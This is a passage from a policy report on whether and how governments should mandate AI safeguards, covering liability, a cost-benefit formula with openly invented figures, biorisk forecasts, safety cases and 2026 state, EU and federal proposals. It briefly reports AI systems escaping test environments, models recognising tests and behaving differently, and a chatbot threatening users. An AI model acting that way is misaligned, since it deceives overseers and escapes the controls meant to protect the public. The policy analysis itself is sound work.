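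Several proposals would strengthen liability for disasters. Governments could make insurance compulsory, which would turn a remote loss into an annual premium. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that a judgment-proof company would not choose to buy insurance. A proposal in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, would make frontier developors jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them could not cover, which would also give them a reason to watch each other. AI Frontiers favours catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends preparing a federal backstop like the one for nuclear accidents.

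Another option is strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off if their own insurance becomes much more expensive and safety improves only slightly.

Insurers and investors in catastrophe bonds both have to price a catastrophe that has never happened. To do that, they need to estimate its probability, which is also the hardest number to find when deciding on a mandate.

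### A formula for the benefit

A government can combine most of the conditions in one line:

yearly benefit = (coverage with the law − coverage without it) × effectiveness × yearly chance of harm × loss

Coverage is the share of relevant AI use that has the safeguard, from 0 to 1, so the part in brackets is how much of the adoption gap the law would close. Effectiveness is the share of the expected harm that the safeguard prevents where it is in place. The chance of harm should include only harm that AI makes possible, because a safeguard on a chatbot does not stop an attacker who doesn't need the chatbot. The loss is the monetary value of the damage if the harm happens, including a value for lives.

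A mandate adds less coverage when strong liability would lead more companies to use the safeguard anyway. It also adds less when inspection is weak, because some companies will ignore the law.

Consider an example in which every figure is invented. Without a law, developers apply a biology classifier to 60% of relevant use. With a law they would apply it to 95%. It prevents half of the harm it is meant to prevent. Each year there is a 1% chance of an AI-assisted disaster costing $100 billion. The yearly benefit is

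(0.95 − 0.60) × 0.5 × 0.01 × $100 billion = $175 million.

If 80% of the people whom the new classifiers block find the same help elsewhere, only a fifth of the benefit remains, or $35 million. If the mandate costs $100 million a year in computing, testing, inspection and lost research, it is worth the money in the first case but not in the second.

Displacement depends on how available and how good the unprotected models are, so treating it as a fixed percentage is a simplification. When 40% of use is unprotected, attackers can easily find an alternative. Suppose the law cut that to 5%. Fewer attackers would bother to move if the remaining models were much worse, but nearly all of them might if one were an excellent open-weight model. A government should therefore estimate displacement for the market the law would create, not for today's.

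The chance of harm can change the answer even more. The table keeps the other invented figures the same.

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Yearly benefit, no displacement | Yearly benefit, 80% displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1.75 million | $0.35 million |
| 0.1% | $17.5 million | $3.5 million |
| 1% | $175 million | $35 million |
| 3% | $525 million | $105 million |
| 10% | $1.75 billion | $350 million |

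If the mandate costs $100 million, it breaks even at a yearly chance of about 0.6% if nobody moves to another model, and about 2.9% if 80% do. These break-even figures are more useful than the benefit itself because officials who don't know the true probability may still be able to judge whether it is likely to be above 0.6%.

### The number nobody knows

No AI-assisted epidemic has happened, so researchers have asked experts to estimate the chance of one. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most participants didn't expect a model to pass that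 test until after 2030, although one model already had.

The formula should use only the increase of 1.2 percentage points. At $11.6 million per death, the value NHTSA used to judge its 2024 braking rule, 100,000 deaths amount to $1.16 trillion. With the invented coverage and effectiveness figures, the mandate's benefit is about $2.4 billion a year, or nearly $500 million with 80% displacement. Both are well above the $100 million cost.

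A model from the Centre for the Governance of AI gives a much higher figure. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a future in which AI raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. With these figures, the same formula gives a yearly benefit of $17.5 billion, a hundred times the benefit in the invented example. Another summary of the work, under almost the same title, describes a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, with about 10,000 expected deaths and $120 billion in damage. Small changes in the assumptions seem to have large effects on the estimates.

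These estimates might be too high. They describe what would happen if AI gave people certain abilities, not what AI has done, and specialists in a danger may overestimate it. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* summarises a 2022 forecasting tournament in which biosecurity experts put the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1%, while superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction but are not specialists, put it at 0.01%. The estimates might also be too low, since the participants in the first study expected AI to progress much more slowly than it had.

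A mandate can be justified even if the danger is probably tiny. Its benefit is proportional to the chance of harm, so a government that is unsure of that chance should use the average of the possible values, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose an official is 90% sure that the chance is 0.01% a year, but thinks there is a 10% possibility that it is 10%. The average is just over 1%, which makes the mandate in the example worth about $177 million a year, so the official should support it. An opponent can fairly reply that almost all of this value depends on the 10% probability given to the higher risk, which may be only a hunch.

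Treating human extinction as an infinite loss cannot settle whether a mandate is justified if infinite losses can appear on both sides. Some people argue that any chance of preventing such a loss justifies any sacrifice. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept the logic but doubt that it helps governments much with AI, because a powerful AI system might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and if democracies held back, research would probably continue in authoritarian countries.

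### How much evidence to demand first

One response to this uncertainty is to wait. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples of this view and criticises it. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and called for an approach based on evidence and science. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of a disaster from human-level AI are not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate them. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, would keep the existing rules until researchers understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, wrote in 2024 that the more a policy commits a government to, the stronger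 the evidence of risk should be.

The case for waiting to impose a mandate is better than its critics sometimes allow, because a mandate's burdens are fairly certain and begin at once, while its benefits depend on a guess. Accepting speculation as enough reason for one law would also justify almost any other.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased towards showing little danger. Companies choose what to disclose. After its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Effects on society are harder to study than test scores, so researchers study them less. New kinds of disaster leave no evidence until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine times before it exploded. Industry also pays for much of the research. Five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had company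 ties that it did not disclose, which is a good reason to read it carefully but doesn't make its argument wrong.

The paper also compares the debate over AI with earlier ones. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change too uncertain to justify drastic measures. The comparison shows that an industry can use demands for more evidence to gain time. Such demands could still be right for AI, because people have also raised alarms about technologies that turned out to be fairly safe.

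The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement for nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 measures, such as registering advanced models, having outsiders assess their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

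Most safeguards would be on the substantive side of that line, or close to it. For example, a law that requires a classifier to block certain biology questions limits what a model may be used for. The 15 measures clearly require only one technical safeguard, the labelling of AI-generated content. Developers would only have to document whether they had shutdown controls. The paper is therefore a strong argument for finding out whether a mandate is necessary, but a much weaker argument for the mandate itself.

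Its proposals would also make lawsuits more effective. A company is harder to sue if it writes nothing down, and lawyers advise engineers to be careful about describing a defect in an email because an opposing lawyer could show it to a jury. If the law requires written risk assessments, and courts can compare them with those of other developers, victims have a better chance of proving carelessness. Casper and colleagues answer the complaint about paperwork by noting that leading developers have already promised to do much of it. Others fear that the information will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded legislators, and that a democracy shouldn't need protection from information.

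Whether to wait also depends on whether a government can undo a mandate. Suppose that the official who is 90% sure that the danger is tiny is considering a mandate that costs $100 million a year, and that one year of research would reveal how large the danger is. (These numbers are invented too.) If the law can easily lapse, the government should act now, because it gains about $77 million on average in the first year and can drop the mandate if the danger proves small. If the law would be permanent, waiting is better. A permanent mandate gains about $77 million a year on average, while a government that waits and legislates only if the danger is real gains about $165 million on average in every later year. But waiting is only worthwhile if someone does the research, and the companies hold much of the necessary information.

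Newsom asked for advice after his veto, and a middle course appeared in June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* for a group that Li led with two others, so some of the people who had asked for strong evidence in 2024 were now defining what counted as strong evidence. They include predictions, simulations, deliberate attacks on models and the history of other industries, along with harms that have already happened. They warn that early choices are hard to reverse, so they argue for building in safety early. Under their motto, "trust but verify", companies should publish information about their systems and outsiders should be able to check it. They also recommend protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful events.

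The report takes no position on any bill, and none of its eight principles states how much evidence would justify requiring a particular safeguard. A reasonable reading is that more burdensome mandates should need more evidence. A duty to report incidents needs little, but a mandate for a safeguard that blocks biologists' questions should need repeated tests showing that models do help novices and that the safeguard prevents this.

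### Rules that wait for a danger sign

People who disagree about the chance of a disaster may still agree on what would change their minds, and a legislature can write those conditions into law. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposed "if-then" commitments, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Developers and governments would promise to take specific precautions if a model reached a stated level of ability or a stated event occurred.

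A conditional mandate would take effect only if a specified sign appeared, such as people without training completing certain laboratory tasks much more often with a model's help. The law would need to state who measures this, how often, and what result triggers the duty. It would also need to state what developers must then do, by what date, and when the duty ends. Sceptics who believe the law will never take effect can vote for it alongside worried people who expect it to take effect next year.

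Defining the sign that triggers a mandate is difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's proposal relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it. It adds that Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies to report critical cyber incidents, and that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. If the sign is a disaster, the duty begins too late to protect the first victims. If it is a test result, the developer may have influenced the test, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently. A legislature can also choose a sign that has already appeared without realising it. Forecasters made a similar mistake when they expected the virology result after 2030, though it had already occurred.

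Conditional rules also require people who are ready to act. Winter and Bullock support a similar strategy they call radical optionality, in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend freely on experts, secure testing facilities, access to information and flexible legal powers. Winter and Bullock point out that such institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for the danger sign before hiring anyone will probably act too late.

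### The case against mandates

Opponents of mandates doubt that governments know enough to write good ones. Winter and Bullock describe the libertarian writer Adam Thierer as arguing for "permissionless innovation". Companies could build what they like without first proving it safe, but would still face legal consequences for harms. Governments would enforce existing laws and help industry set voluntary standards.

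Nuclear power is the best example for this view. Strict rules made reactors so expensive that utilities burned more coal and gas, and Winter and Bullock accept that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from the resulting air pollution. None of those deaths appeared in the nuclear regulators' statistics. An AI safeguard that delayed medical research could do similar hidden damage, since nobody could identify the patients whom the delayed drugs would have saved. Laws can also fail to achieve their purpose. Personal computers soon made Congress's 1992 law on home recording mostly obsolete.

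The Trump administration also argues that AI is essential to competing with other countries, and it favours letting companies police themselves. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump planned to name about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". Self-policing has practical advantages because companies know their models and can change a voluntary control within days, and an accord doesn't need a majority in Congress. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left questions unanswered.

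Opponents of a mandate can argue that too many of the seven conditions are in doubt at once. The chance of harm is a guess, the safeguards keep changing, and attackers can switch to open-weight models. If a government is 80% sure of each of five independent conditions, the chance that all five hold is only about 33%.

The case against mandates is weakest where AI could do the most harm. Winter and Bullock observe that hardly anyone would leave private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market, however badly governments have regulated nuclear power. Someone who believes that AI may soon give individuals comparable power can't consistently argue that existing law is enough. People who oppose all mandates therefore usually believe that AI will be less powerful than its developers expect, and the progress of the past two years has made that belief harder to defend.

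Self-policing also leaves each company to decide what its promises mean. Amodei signed the accord, but according to Rugaber and colleagues, he said the same day that the way to address AI's risks was "still under discussion". Research on market incentives suggests that companies protect outsiders less than customers, and the accord does not change that.

### The case for mandates

On 16 September 2026, two weeks before the accord, 20 organisations and five individuals argued in a letter to Senate leaders that companies could not write their own safety rules. As evidence, they cited incidents that summer involving groups of AI agents and several whistleblowers' accounts. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and FAR.AI, the organisation behind the security leaderboard. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published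 the letter.

The letter calls for the government, not the companies, to set binding and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI. It also calls for independent auditors to examine models, including before companies use them internally, and for Congress to set a federal minimum without preventing states from going further. The signatories accept that voluntary transparency has improved but point out that it extends only as far as companies allow.

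The letter doesn't name any safeguard, so it can't be judged against most of the seven conditions. Its evidence is strongest on the adoption gap, since several developers had disclosed serious failures in the months before it. Those failures are weaker evidence about benefits, because they don't show that a particular rule would have prevented them. A duty to contain models during testing would have addressed them more directly than a duty to filter users' questions.

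Public opinion has also moved towards regulation. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Democrats will control Congress in 2027, and members have circulated proposals for federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their own systems. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. There is no agreement yet on which of these ideas should go into a final bill, or whether it should override state laws. The poll supports taking some action, but it doesn't show which safeguards, such as a kill switch or a classifier, the law should require.

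OpenAI made the more surprising request for binding rules in June 2026. Its blueprint argues that voluntary commitments are not enough and that democratic governments should decide the rules. Large developers would have to assess severe risks, put appropriate safeguards in place, protect unreleased weights, report serious incidents and hire an independent auditor every year. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would need its evaluation before public release. These federal rules would replace state laws on the same risks. Companies would still be liable for severe harms, and complying with the rules would not give them blanket protection.

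However, CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed the legal deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that this makes a "mandatory" evaluation closer to advice. Publicity and the threat of lawsuits may be enough for ordinary risks, but neither can reverse a biological attack. The rule would also be weakest when CAISI had the most work. A deadline does protect companies from a slow or hostile agency, which is a concern after the government shut down Anthropic's models for nearly three weeks. As a compromise, the institute suggests that a missed deadline lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

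Many people asked why a company would request its own regulation, and commercial interest is probably part of the answer. The institute finds several ways the blueprint would suit the company. "Safety" covers only catastrophic risks, which leaves out the privacy, fraud and discrimination rules that cost a consumer business money every day. A startup would face audits and evaluations just as it became large enough to compete with OpenAI. CAISI would develop its tests with the companies it was testing, which would give them a large say in what counts as dangerous.

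A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. Carmakers that had already fitted airbags would have gained from a law requiring them, but the law would still have saved lives. A better check than motive is whether the rule would ever force the company proposing it to do something it would rather not do. OpenAI's blueprint would make the company pay for audits and publish unwelcome findings, but OpenAI would still decide whether to release a model. Anthropic has the same commercial interests, but its competing proposal, published eight days later, concedes more by letting the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

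## Choosing what the rule requires

A legislature that decides to mandate safeguards must also choose what the law will tell developers to do, because a company can comply with a badly worded rule and leave the public no safer. For example, hardly anyone thinks a public model should help with weapons of mass destruction. A law against such help could require a specific technology, set a result to reach, require a plan or state a broad principle.

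### One duty in four forms

The clauses in this table are illustrations, not quotations from any law, and the 100 hours is an invented figure.

| Form of rule | The duty to stop weapons help, written that way |
|---|---|
| Named technology (a design standard) | The developer must run a separate classifier on every request and answer, and must block those that concern the making of a listed weapon. |
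| Measured result (a performance standard) | The regulator's expert testers, given 100 hours, must fail to find a universal jailbreak that gets the model to help with a listed weapon. |
| Documented process (a management-based rule) | The developer must publish a plan that states how it tests whether its model could help someone make a weapon and what it will do if so, and must follow the plan. |
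| Broad principle | The developer must take reasonable care to prevent its model from giving significant help to anyone trying to make a weapon of mass destruction. |

Naming the technology is easiest for the regulator. An inspector only has to confirm that the classifier is running, and a company knows exactly what to install. But a company can comply with a classifier so poor or so lenient that it blocks almost nothing. The wording can also outlaw improvements. Anthropic's cheaper design of January 2026 would break this rule because it sends only suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. Developers of open-weight models couldn't guarantee compliance, so the clause could amount to a ban on those models that the legislature never debated.

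A rule that requires a measured result lets the developer choose the method, but the regulator has to do the testing. For that it needs skilled attackers, a set of weapons questions that it can't publish, access to the version that the public uses, and money to repeat the test for each new model. It also has to decide how long a model's safeguards must withstand attack. Britain's AI Security Institute compared two models, and the better-protected one held out against an expert for just over seven hours. That model would have passed a five-hour minimum, but a 100-hour minimum might ban every leading model on the market.

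A requirement set as a percentage is even harder to enforce than one set in hours. Suppose the law lets a filter miss only one attempt in 100,000, so that an attacker who tries a thousand times has a 1% chance of success. To be 95% confident that a filter meets this standard, testers need about 300,000 independent attempts with no successes, because a filter exactly at the limit would stop that many in a row only 5% of the time. The British institute's trial of 22 models averaged about 82,000 attempts per model.

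Developers can game a measured result by training the model on questions like those in the test, or by submitting a stricter version than the one they sell. The rule also needs a limit on false refusals, or a model that refused every biology question would pass.

Legislators need to know much less to require a documented process, because they don't have to decide which safeguards work. The regulator needs people who can read a technical plan and compare it with what the company did. The easiest way to game the rule is to promise little. A company can hardly break a promise to "take appropriate measures", so the rule discourages it from committing to a specific test by a specific date. A company can also rewrite its plan just before releasing a model that would have breached it. Legislators can limit both tricks by listing what a plan must contain and requiring companies to explain each change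 publicly.

A broad principle covers dangers and methods that nobody had thought of when the law passed, such as new jailbreaks. It needs a regulator with good judgment and a large legal budget, because disputes over what "reasonable" meant end in court. Companies game it by collecting consultants' reports and comparisons with their rivals, which can make carelessness look reasonable if all the rivals are careless. Officials can also abuse a vague principle by interpreting it more strictly for companies they dislike than for those they favour.

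The best form of rule depends on how much the companies differ and how well the government can measure the harm. Requiring a specific product worked for unleaded petrol because every catalytic converter needed the same fuel. Requiring a measured result worked for car emissions because inspectors could measure grams per mile with an instrument. AI developers have different models and release them in different ways, and nobody can count the weapons that safeguards have prevented. In such cases governments usually require plans or set principles instead, which largely explains the existing AI laws.

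### Principles first, rules later

Governments can also change the form of a rule as they learn. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice as a spectrum from principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to specific rules, such as a requirement that developers test for dangerous abilities by following a named protocol. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce than principles, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking. The right point on the spectrum can differ between requirements in the same law.

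They advise governments to begin by making high-level principles compulsory, with specific rules where these are already possible. Regulators and independent third parties should watch closely how developers apply the principles. This oversight is essential because without it each developer would decide for itself what the principles meant, and governments should urgently hire and train people to do it. The law should probably become more specific over time.

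The advice rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that someone who rejects them might reasonably want more detailed rules from the start. Most have held up since 2024, some better than others. The judgments in the right-hand column are this report's own.

| Assumption made in 2024 | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Still true. Models got out of test environments at several companies in 2026, and forecasters put a virology result years away when a model had already achieved it. |
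| Many safety practices are at an early stage | Partly out of date. Defences against known jailbreaks exist and work fairly well, but methods for containing AI agents are still new. |
| Developers are best placed to invent better practices | Mostly true. Anthropic replaced its own classifier design within about a year. |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Still true. Two of the four developers that FAR.AI tested had not adopted defences that the others already used. |
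| Regulators have limited expertise and access to information | Less true in Britain, whose testers are highly skilled, but even they depend on companies' consent. |
| Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules | Plausible where officials have skilled testers, and doubtful elsewhere. |
| Developers can cope with uncertain rules | True of the richest companies, at a price. |

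The change in the second row matters most for safeguards against AI help with weapons. A regulator could turn FAR.AI's Minimal Standard into a specific rule now and update it as new attacks appear, while relying on a general principle for the containment of AI agents for a few more years. Treating all safeguards alike would mean either waiting too long to regulate jailbreaks or writing specific rules for agents too early.

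Two of the assumptions are also in tension, because officials who know too little to write a good rule may also know too little to recognize a bad plan. Schuett and colleagues partly address this by involving third parties and urging governments to build expertise quickly, but the problem returns whenever a legislature passes the law without funding that expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI's proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI has the same weakness.

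Recent events cast the most doubt on the assumption about uncertainty. In 2024 the obvious risk of a vague rule was that a company might spend too much on lawyers or delay a useful product. The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 suggested a worse risk, that a government in conflict with a developer could do much the same under a law that only required models to be "safe". This is a good reason to pair any broad principle with published guidance, written reasons for each decision and a quick appeal. It doesn't show that detailed rules are better, because a hostile official can also enforce them selectively.

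### Requiring a safety case

A law can also state a principle and make the developer prove that it has met it. The usual tool for this is a safety case, a structured argument like the one the AI Security Institute sketched for misuse safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where regulators had traditionally relied on rules about product design. After accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics argued that these rules did not push companies to examine the safety of the whole system.

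Unlike a safety framework, a safety case covers a single system, and the developer must use it to justify the framework as well as show that the system complies. If a company's framework allows release whenever a model scores below a certain level on a biology test, the company must explain in the safety case why a score below that level means the risk is acceptable. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

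Buhl and colleagues sketch an example safety case with the four parts that every case needs. The scope is a model that anyone with a free account can use, while an AI assistant flags suspicious activity to staff. The objective is that the model has less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument, called an inability argument, is that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The evidence includes tests of dangerous abilities, expert advice on which abilities would be dangerous, and a report from outside attackers. The case allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and build tools around it, and for a certain amount of further training. Beyond that, the developer has to write a new case.

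They offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that it would be sufficient for any real system. No test could directly establish that a system meets the objective, since it would take about 30 million years without such an event to be 95% confident that the yearly chance was below one in 10 million. The developer has to infer this from smaller facts, and each step of the inference can be wrong.

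The inability argument is also becoming unavailable for the most capable models, as Claude Fable 5's abilities in biology showed. For a model like that, Buhl and colleagues suggest arguing that effective safeguards are in place, or that the system will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Both arguments are harder to make, because the first requires showing that safeguards hold against people who adapt to them, and the second depends on tests that the model may recognise as tests.

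They name three things that have to improve before safety cases can guide decisions. Researchers need a method for writing the cases. They also need new techniques for showing that more dangerous future systems are safe, because nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Developers and regulators need the staff and procedures to review the cases. Progress since 2024 has been uneven, though the AI Security Institute's worked example is an advance in method.

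These conditions support the order that Buhl and colleagues recommend, in which governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases now, fund research, help a market of independent reviewers grow, and consider using the cases to check compliance with later laws. If a legislature required safety cases now, few of its officials could judge them.

Critics cited in the paper warn that safety cases can give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and equally hard to review. The paper accepts that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in other industries, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. A developer could game the requirement by writing a persuasive document that includes only favourable evidence. To counter this, the regulator could pay a separate team to write the best argument that the model is dangerous, which officials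 could compare with the developer's case.

### What existing laws require

Most frontier AI laws require developers to write and publish a plan, but not to use a particular safeguard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly favoured licensing powerful models a few years ago, and that federal policymakers later turned against state regulation of them. It still finds signs that lawmakers agree developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

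California's Senate Bill 53 is the model for the other states. It requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The listed causes include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides whether a model has become dangerously capable, what it does to reduce the danger, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The company must review the framework every year and explain any significant change within 30 days. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

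A company could obey Senate Bill 53 and sell a model with no misuse classifier. It would have to describe how it handles the risk of the model helping with weapons, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of protection. The law in effect requires each company to keep the promises it chooses to make in its framework. If a framework promises a classifier, for example, the company would break the law by switching it off without changing the framework.

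AEI defends this approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. That was a fair argument in 2025, when California passed the law and officials had little evidence about which safeguards worked. It is weaker for defences against known jailbreaks, where the evidence has since improved a great deal. The approach also depends on somebody reading the frameworks and embarrassing companies that make weak promises, which the law can't guarantee.

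In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with a broad ban on large developers deploying any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, which is less time than California allows, but otherwise requires much the same documents.

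Illinois followed in mid-2026 with Senate Bill 315, which adds compulsory independent audits. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the three laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) also says they could become one in practice. If they do, the standard will require companies to have a safety framework. An auditor in Illinois can find that a company ignored its framework, but a company that follows a weak one has a good defence.

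The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, starts with principles. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models adequately secure. It doesn't define how much they must reduce the risks. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply, or try to satisfy the Commission in another way.

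Signatories promise to write a safety framework and to examine four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk and promise to go ahead with a model only if it meets them. Their safeguards must withstand deliberate attack. The code gives examples, such as filtering training data, filtering requests and answers, and training the model to refuse, but does not require any particular one.

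The European and Californian approaches produce similar paperwork, but they differ when a company's plan is bad. California can penalise a company that fails to write, publish or follow a framework, or that lies about its risks. It has no clear power to object to a complete and honest framework for allowing too much danger. In Europe the duty to reduce systemic risk applies whatever the company's plan contains, so the Commission can challenge the plan. Whether it will do so depends on its expertise.

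Broad wording has already caused trouble for the European duty to report serious incidents. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says the duty depends on a single definition whose scope is uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it reported the breach of an Australian government health portal a month later. The institute attributes this at least partly to the uncertainty, and favours a reading closer to the law's purpose along with stronger incentives to report voluntarily. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, such as a death or serious damage to property, so a model that breaks into a computer system without causing such harm may not count, even though regulators need that kind of warning.

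### The federal proposals of late 2026

Congress has passed none of the federal bills, but by early December 2026 three serious ones were competing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They go further than the state laws because someone other than the developer would judge whether the developer had done enough. The table also includes Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October.

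| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Who would judge it | When the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Have an adequate safety framework, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | When it is dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | The regulator, relying on independent verification organisations | By refusing approval |
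| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Meet safety standards that the government sets | Government evaluators working inside the companies | When the Commerce Secretary finds it unacceptably dangerous |
| Anthropic's draft | Test models, publish safety plans and model reports, report major incidents | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | When a judge agrees that it poses a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage |

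Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July. It is a management-based rule that would also have a licensed verifier assess whether a developer's framework, properly followed, is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk. A company could therefore no longer satisfy the law with a complete but weak plan. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising so far because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, a group that supports independent verifiers, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

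Under the FRONTIER Act, the safeguards required to stop a model from helping with weapons would depend on what a verifier considered adequate. One verifier might insist on a classifier that withstands expert attack, while another might accept a model trained to refuse. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that there is no independent market of such verifiers yet. It argues that the government must provide the assessments at first and gradually hand them over to approved private organisations, while keeping the power to act if those organisations fail. That order seems safer, because a new verifier would have no track record from which to judge its leniency.

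In October, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argued that AI companies could not be relied on to police themselves, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. On 3 December he introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising the Trump administration's current approach. A licence is a powerful way to enforce a rule, but it doesn't determine which safeguards are required. The criteria for granting it matter more than the licence itself, because a licence works like a performance standard if the regulator publishes a test that applicants must pass, but like a broad principle, with the same room for favouritism, if the regulator decides case by case.

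The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents it as a minimum that states may build on. It includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills. Government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before release, and the models would have to meet government standards. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

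The draft also covers matters that no safeguard can address. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grow, or the resources it puts into developing them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. These powers might matter more than any filter, but they would let one office influence the pace of a whole industry. The case for them also depends on a danger that is harder to test for than help with weapons.

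They think its biggest weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the president signed the bill in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. CAISI would need time to write standards and hire evaluators, but a short list of interim duties, such as resistance to published jailbreaks, could cover the gap, as interim emission limits did for cars.

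### Anthropic's draft and its damage threshold

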